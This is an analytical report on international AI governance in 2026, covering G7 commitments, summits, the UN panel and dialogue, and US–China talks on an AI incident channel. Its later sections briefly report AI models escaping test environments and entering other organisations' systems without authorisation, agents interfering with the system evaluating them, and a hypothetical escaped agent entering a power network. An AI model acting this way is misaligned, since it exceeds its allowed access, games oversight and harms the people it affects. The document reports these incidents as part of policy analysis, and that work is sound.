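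Many of the members are more immediately worried about access to American models. On 12 June, days before the Évian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes the order as a demand to block foreign nationals. At Évian, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models, partly for cyber defence. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories still want reassurance about access, but do not name the countries because the account comes from an off-the-record discussion in July.

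Allies who fear losing access to American technology have a reason to accept American terms, which could help if the United States ever included safety rules in those terms. They also have a reason to build their own models. Bitter counts hundreds of billions of dollars going into programmes to make G7 members less dependent on American technology. If those programmes produce new frontier developers, more governments will have dangerous models to contain.

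### European law and American preference

The G7 governments disagree about whether to bind companies. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers, whereas President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks them to voluntarily give the government early access to models and rules out mandatory licensing. The gap is a little narrower than this suggests, because the EU has postponed some of its duties by 16 months and American developers that sell in Europe have to follow European rules there.

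The division helps explain why the G7's texts are so permissive. A joint statement needs the consent of both sides, and both can sign voluntary guidance. Tanner and colleagues say the Évian commitments on minors include a move towards harmonised rules, but the leaders' call itself repeatedly defers to national circumstances and legal frameworks.

Kirton argues that neither the US government nor its technology firms want to deal with separate regulations in every G7 member or in 50 American states. Their interest in uniform rules makes it easier to agree on matters such as how to format a safety report, where everyone gains from doing the same thing. It helps much less with a rule that would require a developer to hold back a profitable model.

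### From voluntary reports to enforceable standards

Supporters of the Hiroshima process argue that shared reporting can prepare the way for stronger rules. A company that fills in the questionnaire may discover gaps in its procedures. Companies can read one another's reports and begin to use the same terms and tests. Customers can ask for a report before they buy, and governments can favour companies that file good ones. Legislators would then have an established practice to write into law. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Kyosovska, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) summarises a dialogue whose participants took a similar view, describing disclosure as the foundation of voluntary frameworks.

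The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. Bogen and colleagues found that reporting helped companies clarify responsibilities and bring their policies together. But the reports were hard to compare, and fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted one. They also cite interviews in which University of Tokyo researchers heard objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Companies may like a shared format but still oppose comparisons that would expose their weaknesses.

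Critics object that the process binds nobody. A developer can stay out or give accurate but vague answers, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to take part. Reporting also doesn't change the incentives in a race, since a company that gains by releasing a model before its rivals still gains after describing its safety policy to the OECD. The objection shows that the reports are not a safeguard in themselves. It is weaker against the hope that they will lead to law, although the G7 countries still have no shared law three years after the code appeared.

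At Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, proposes accepting the offer but including governments and civil society alongside companies in the process and making the resulting framework enforceable.

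Wheeler points to two precedents in finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that fall short risk being blacklisted, which damages their standing in financial markets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Central bankers founded that committee in 1974, although Wheeler says G7 leaders created it after the 2008 crisis. The precedents still show that standards can become compulsory in practice without a new treaty.

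It would be harder to do the same for AI. A blacklist works when the country on it needs something the others control. G7 members could exclude a foreign developer from their markets or withhold chips from it, but the other six would struggle to put such pressure on the United States, which has most of the leading companies and much of the computing power. Wheeler's examples deal mainly with competition, such as giving smaller firms access to computing power, so negotiators would have to add rules on dangerous capabilities. They would also need the support of the US government, which prefers voluntary measures and takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

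## Who has agreed to what outside the G7

China, India, South Korea, Brazil, the Gulf states and all of Africa are outside the G7. Their governments have signed summit declarations, taken part in a UN dialogue and, in some cases, joined an organisation that China promotes. The United States and China have signed the same text at only two of the four main summits, and neither text limits what a developer may build. Countries in every inhabited region except Latin America support the strictest text so far, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were not among its first signatories.

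### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya | None of the governments that attended |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States, India and the UAE | China, which attended |
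| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

At the Bletchley summit, governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. They did not promise to restrict anything. China signed too, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, its leaders later praised the summit repeatedly, and Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi both called for measures to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

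The Seoul summit came closest to setting a rule. Ministers said they would work out thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without mitigation. Their examples included substantial help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Separately, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The signatories included Meta, xAI and Mistral, as well as Zhipu from China and two organisations from the UAE. That promise goes further than the Hiroshima code, which doesn't specify when a developer should stop. But it is voluntary, and each company decides how much risk to accept.

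The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Its statement dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, innovation and energy use, and mentioned safety as one aim among several. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. In a speech at the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while Britain said it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a meeting about accelerating AI, where interest in significant regulation seemed to have waned.

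The hosts of the New Delhi summit made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, alongside others such as economic growth, skills and wider access to computing power. The declaration relies on voluntary initiatives, which helps to explain how the United States and China could both accept it.

The names of the summits show the same shift, from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Between 2023 and 2026, the number of signatories roughly tripled while attention to extreme risks shrank, as one would expect if breadth trades off against depth. Paris fits this pattern poorly, because two governments with leading testing institutes refused to sign even though the text would have committed them to very little on safety.

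### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN's advantage is that every state already belongs. In 2024 its members promised in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly then set up both in a single resolution.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws its 40 experts from all five UN regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel has a three-year remit and publishes a report every year, with shorter briefs in between. The chairs have made no policy recommendations because they think doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel's findings easier for rival governments to accept, but someone else has to turn a finding about, say, loss of control into a rule.

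The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN invited all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to a UN news report carried by allAfrica (2026). Tanner and colleagues summarise an off-the-record discussion in which several participants called Geneva the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

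Before the meeting, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

In this ranking, a government that put safety second was not voting against it. Most UN members also have no frontier developer to restrain, and a ministry that cannot test a model will naturally ask for the means to test before it discusses what to prohibit. Still, if negotiators bring the UN a draft that contains only restrictions, it will leave out what most governments there want most.

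The dialogue also has little time or power. The General Assembly has so far given it only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva, and a White House adviser spoke there about adoption and economic growth. The participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific matter, such as how to respond to an incident with an open-weight model. These limits remain despite wide interest in AI. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

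### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's Premier Li proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that Trump left before the leaders' sessions. In July 2026, at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

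No Western country signed, and few African countries did. The low number of African signatories is more surprising, since China presents the organisation as a partner for countries that want to build their own AI and close what it calls an "intelligence gap". Speakers in Tanner and colleagues' discussion described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. China's planning agency did publish an action plan at the same conference, but its eight areas of cooperation, which include computing, open ecosystems and security governance, don't place limits on anyone.

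Chan and Alden, of the London foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that competing G7-led and China-led regimes could split technical standards. They also warn that new bodies such as the UN panel could lack substance. For catastrophic risks, a split would do the most harm to testing. If one bloc's laboratories certify that a model can't help with a biological weapon and the other bloc's laboratories don't accept the result, each side will suspect the other of using safety as a trade barrier. A model that one bloc considers dangerous may then remain on sale in the other.

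China already helps other countries more directly than through diplomacy, by releasing open-weight models. Participants in the same discussion thought these releases accounted for most of its capacity-building. The models help a university in Nairobi or São Paulo at almost no cost, but releasing them also makes the biological risk harder to contain.

### What the other powers want

India, Brazil, South Korea, the UAE and the African states have different reasons for taking part, but all of them depend to some extent on technology that other countries control.

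India wants to build AI as well as buy it. Its government subsidises shared computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups, and used the New Delhi summit to press for wider access to AI resources. Brazil has put more weight on sovereignty. It adopted a plan in 2024 to spend about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) on AI over several years. When it hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, the leaders issued a statement calling for a central UN role in AI governance and fair access for developing countries.

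South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. The country has more to bargain with than most because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the specialised memory that advanced AI chips need. The UAE offers money, energy and land. It is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, but it needs American export licences for the chips. South Korea, the UAE and India have all joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group.

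African governments are at an earlier stage, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy concentrates on development, skills, data and infrastructure. Several African leaders, including those of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo, sit on a new AI commission with the heads of technology companies. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Access also matters for safety, because a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Hausa, and Nigerians are best placed to discover that. In a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit in November, the UN panel reported that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African ones.

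These countries may therefore take part only if they get access. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called for help in obtaining it. An AI agreement could offer models, computing power and testing expertise to governments that accept its safety rules and admit its inspectors.

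One of the bargain's two weaknesses is that some forms of access create the danger the rules are meant to prevent. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model over the internet, but chips give the recipient lasting computing capacity that inspectors would have to track. A safe offer would include plenty of online access and some supervised chips, but no weights for models that could help someone cause mass deaths.

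The other weakness is competition. Suppose that access to the best American models is worth 10 a year to a government, and that a free Chinese model is worth 8. Losing the American models would then leave the government only 2 worse off, so it will accept only rules whose burden is less than 2. Tanner and colleagues' participants noted that several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less available or less affordable. The June order that made Anthropic shut down two models worldwide has probably given foreign buyers another reason to look for alternatives, since a long-term promise of access is less credible from a supplier that can cut it off for its own reasons.

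### Do they reject safety rules?

Powers outside the G7 have a mixed record of accepting safety rules, judging by their laws and the agreements they have signed. People in Washington and some European capitals sometimes assume that these powers care about growth and will not accept such rules.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to have a way to deal with safety incidents. South Korea is one of the few countries with a binding national rule aimed at frontier models. The rule is mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

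China requires many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment before release, but the assessments focus largely on political and other forbidden content. A non-binding official framework from 2025 covers loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion said the risk categories from the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law and are leading officials to track those risks. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

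Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. The bill, which also needed the lower house's approval, focuses mainly on people's rights. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and recommend against a separate AI law for now.

The best evidence against the assumption is a statement that Norway and Finland organised on the eve of the UN General Assembly's main debate. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Kenya, South Africa, the UAE, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and Türkiye were among them. They called for:

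- companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks;
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, while ensuring that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

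No G7 text goes as far. The leaders also asked that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, so the wording already includes the bargain described above.

Signing the statement was easy for most signatories, because few of them host a company that mandatory testing would delay. States with more at stake were more cautious. The United States, China, India, Brazil, South Korea, Britain, France and Japan were not among the first signatories, and only five of the G20's 19 countries signed at the start. The list remained open, so others may have joined later. Still, the first signatures show that G7 membership does not determine whether a state is willing to accept safety rules. Canada and Germany signed with Kenya and South Africa, while the American government has been the most openly sceptical of all.

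### Bridgetown and a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply these. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also urged states to develop the framework within a year and to include credible independent oversight.

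Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so that deadline will fall to his successor. Governments did not adopt the framework at the Bridgetown summit, which instead produced the Bridgetown Call to Action. It urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister saw this as a response to the Finnish and Norwegian statement.

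allAfrica reports that Mottley agreed an AI company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could shut off a company's models in an emergency. The switch would protect Barbados from a service it had bought and no longer trusted, but not from an agent attacking from a data centre abroad, which only the company or its host government could shut down. Liability could help in that case, because a company that expects to pay for damage in any country has a reason to prevent it, provided that a court with power over the company will enforce the judgment.

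The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a separate initiative, the Paris Call, in a video message and said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. If the EU imposed this condition, companies that rejected the voluntary text would face a serious penalty. A country the size of Barbados could not make the same threat alone, but a large group of such countries might.

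### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 after the group's summit in Miami in December 2026. The G20 is a promising place for an agreement because its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Korea and South Africa. In September Andy Burnham said that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee what he wanted to broker. The proposed Manchester Compact has four elements, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

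1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks. Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript that Byrne published.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

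Burnham described the list as the start of a conversation, and there is no draft agreement yet. Openness and independent checks will be the easiest to agree on, since some companies already accept a degree of both and the Finnish and Norwegian statement asks for much the same.

Control is harder to ensure, given the AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety techniques. Taken literally, the principle would require governments to stop companies from building systems that nobody knows how to control. Burnham has not said that it would. If it means only that companies should try their best, it adds little to what they have already promised.

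The fourth principle could be the hardest for states outside the G7 to accept. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate on getting powerful models to good actors and not make them available to bad ones. Developers probably could not do that with open-weight models, which are the ones many poorer countries can afford. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would help them test models, but it has not yet offered them models or computing power of their own.

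The first reactions focused mainly on who would accept the principles. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Politico expects Britain to begin by seeking consensus on technical standards for advanced AI. The AI Security Institute planned to publish proposals for such standards before the Miami summit.

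Standards are a sensible place to start, because states find them easier to agree on than restraint. But Britain will be asking for them without a dedicated AI law of its own. It intends to seek international agreement first and legislate afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order avoids a British law that clashes with the eventual standard, but Britain would be more persuasive in seeking binding rules for other countries' companies if it had already passed some for its own.

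Politico compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's work as G20 chair in 2009, when he persuaded members to strengthen financial regulation. Brown had the advantage that a crisis had already hurt almost all of them. Burnham is asking governments to act before a catastrophe, and Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", though he has acknowledged some risks from AI.

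The G20 also works by consensus, so a single member can block a text or remove its substance. Rogers (2026), in *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, points out that the United States boycotted the group's 2025 summit in South Africa and now prefers deals centred on Washington. In 2027 the United States will have an alternative to the G20, because it will chair the G7 while Britain chairs the G20.

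## What the United States and China have agreed

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both committed in writing to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither commitment limits the AI that companies may build or militaries may use. In speeches and interviews, American officials have described further understandings, including one on military decisions.

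### Why this pair matters most

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the UN panel's count of the largest AI clusters, and China has about 15%, so a rule that both governments enforced at home would cover about 90%. An agreement between the United States and every country except China could cover up to 85%, but it would leave out the rival that American officials most fear losing to. Chinese developers may have access to more computing power than China's share suggests, because they can rent it from data centres abroad.

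The United States has five times China's computing power but a much smaller lead in model performance. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Because the gap is so small, either government could expect to lose ground quickly if it alone held its companies back.

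The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2026 dialogue began, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump took office.

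### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, however, China's Foreign Ministry said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

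In interviews, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Researchers at Fudan University point out that Bessent's wording covers criminals and terrorists but not the two states' own actions.

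Having terrorists as a shared enemy makes agreement easier, but a serious protocol would require China to restrict some of its companies' open-weight releases, because terrorists can download them too.

### Washington in September

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York a few days before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and called for AI to stay under human control.

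After the summit, each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts agree on the substance, which is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. There is a minor difference in timing, as the White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November and China's State Council wrote "in" November.

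The names they use for the technology could matter more. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Its text promises a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text says "AI incidents". If both sides mean the same thing, the difference is only stylistic. But if an American official later decided that "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced systems, China would receive fewer alerts than it expects. Before the talks, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted that they would settle only basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, but the two governments' texts still use different terms for AI itself.

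### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. Exchanging methods would not oblige anyone to use them or to hold back a model that failed a test.

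Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to China's state news agency (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account presents these as each leader's own remarks, not as an agreement, and mentions neither military AI nor the incident channel. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI at the wider summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that day.

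The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover even a drone choosing a single target, while under the second, software could choose targets on its own once a human had approved the operation.

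Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding is so far less firmly established than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though it covers more. Trump and Xi could put it in writing when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

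| Subject | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In both governments' September texts |
| Channel for reporting incidents | In both governments' September texts |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Affirmed by Biden and Xi in 2024 |
| Human control of AI in general | In China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, as Xi's view |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | In Bessent's speech of 10 November, as an expectation |
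| Human involvement in military decisions | In Bessent's interview of 20 November |
| Keeping models from criminals and terrorists | In Bessent's interview in May |

### An incident channel without instructions

The channel is the most concrete result so far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments' public statements leave three matters open:

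- What triggers an alert. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Nobody has said whether an American developer's accident in a third country would count.
- Who staffs it. The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, but an alert at three in the morning would need someone on duty who understands both AI and military signals. The two governments are also working on their military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports, so an official might have to choose between two lines.
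- What follows. The government that receives a warning might have to answer, share technical data, help to shut a system down or simply hold its fire.

These details would decide whether the channel worked. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's network. The American company has to notice the escape and tell its own government, and an official has to judge the incident serious enough to report to China. The message has to reach Beijing before Chinese engineers find the agent, because a warning that arrives even an hour after they find it will look like an excuse.

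Even a prompt message might not convince the other side, because a government that had launched a real attack could send the same one. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common approach to responding, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua University have the same worry about cyber incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Reporting small accidents would help to build that habit, since each side could check some of the other's messages against what it already knew. This favours a low reporting threshold at first, even if most of the alerts turn out to be minor.

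The channel would be most useful against accidental conflict. It could also limit the damage from a cyberattack or an escaped agent if the warning came early enough, but it would not stop a company from building an agent that could escape.

### Distillation, chips and the American lead

The two governments are negotiating amid a dispute over distillation, a form of copying in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Before the May summit, the White House science office alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba,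 according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute makes even technical cooperation harder. Each side has to learn something about how the other's models behave to compare safety tests properly, and American officials who believe China is already copying American models will want to reveal as little as possible.

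Chips are a second grievance. Roytburg reports that looser American export controls were among Xi's main requests in September, but the published description of the dialogue does not mention them. Around the time of the May summit, the US Commerce Department let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total, on conditions that included routing the chips through the United States for testing. China suspected that the detour would allow tampering, and Bessent said in November that there had been few orders. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened the controls again.

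Both sides have a reasonable argument: the United States can say that safety talks should not depend on a trade concession, and China can reply that a partner trying to hold back China's AI industry has a motive to call for caution. The researchers at Fudan University treat chips as the test of either side's sincerity that is easiest to verify.

In May, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China, and after Shenzhen he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This rules out slowing down alone, but the two countries could still slow down together without changing the gap between them. Trump, however, has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership.

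Each side has also dismissed warnings about AI as an attempt to help the other. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Trump called warnings about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" to help the United States.

### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that mistrust need not rule out an agreement. She says the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes they both want to avoid. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps of development to slow or pause when the signs appear, rather than negotiate how fast AI should develop. Her examples include a rapid rise in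 the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and sudden jumps in the use of computing power. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both countries are better off keeping the agreement.

The earlier example of two racing powers shows what this requires. A power gets 3 points if both hold back and 4 if it races alone. If its rival would catch it with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *c*, cheating is worth 4 − *pc* on average, so complying is better when *pc* is more than 1. With a penalty of 2 points, the rival has to catch more than half of all violations. This calculation does not depend on trust. But if a secret breakthrough were worth 20 points instead of 4, *pc* would have to exceed 17, and a penalty of 2 would not deter cheating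 even if detection were certain. Wagman's argument is therefore much stronger for a long competition than for a race that one side expects to win outright.

Wagman's warning signs may also have come too late. AI already leads a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research, and Wagman describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as trying to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. If these count as warning signs, the two countries should already be slowing down, which neither government has proposed. Otherwise, negotiators have to set a higher threshold without knowing how close it is to the danger. They would also depend on companies' measurements of their own work and on tests that models can recognise as tests.

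Even if both sides were perfectly honest, they would face the harder problem of agreeing when each must stop. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and the pact requires everyone to stop at a certain level of capability. The Americans would reach it first and wait while the Chinese caught up, losing the lead that Bessent calls essential. If both countries instead paused on the same date, China would be stuck in second place. Inspectors cannot settle which rule is fair, so the two governments would have to bargain over it. Washington could offer chips and Beijing could offer to curb distillation, but neither subject appears in the published description of their dialogue.

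## Whether the commitments cover the dangerous activity

A pact that makes developers stop at a certain level of capability needs a way to tell when a model has reached that level. It also has to apply at the stage when the danger arises, which depends on the risk. Outsiders can misuse a model for a biological attack or cyberattack once the developer releases it or a thief copies its weights. Loss of control can begin earlier, while the company is still training the model, testing it or using it for research. Where AI competition makes war more likely, the danger comes from military use of AI, which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law both exclude.

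Several of the incidents of 2026 began inside companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Companies also use unreleased models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic published data in December 2026 on three internal models, the newest of which scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that another unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover such a model while staff use it to build the next one.

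### Compute thresholds

Most rules for frontier models start from a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes this threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may need closer attention. The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

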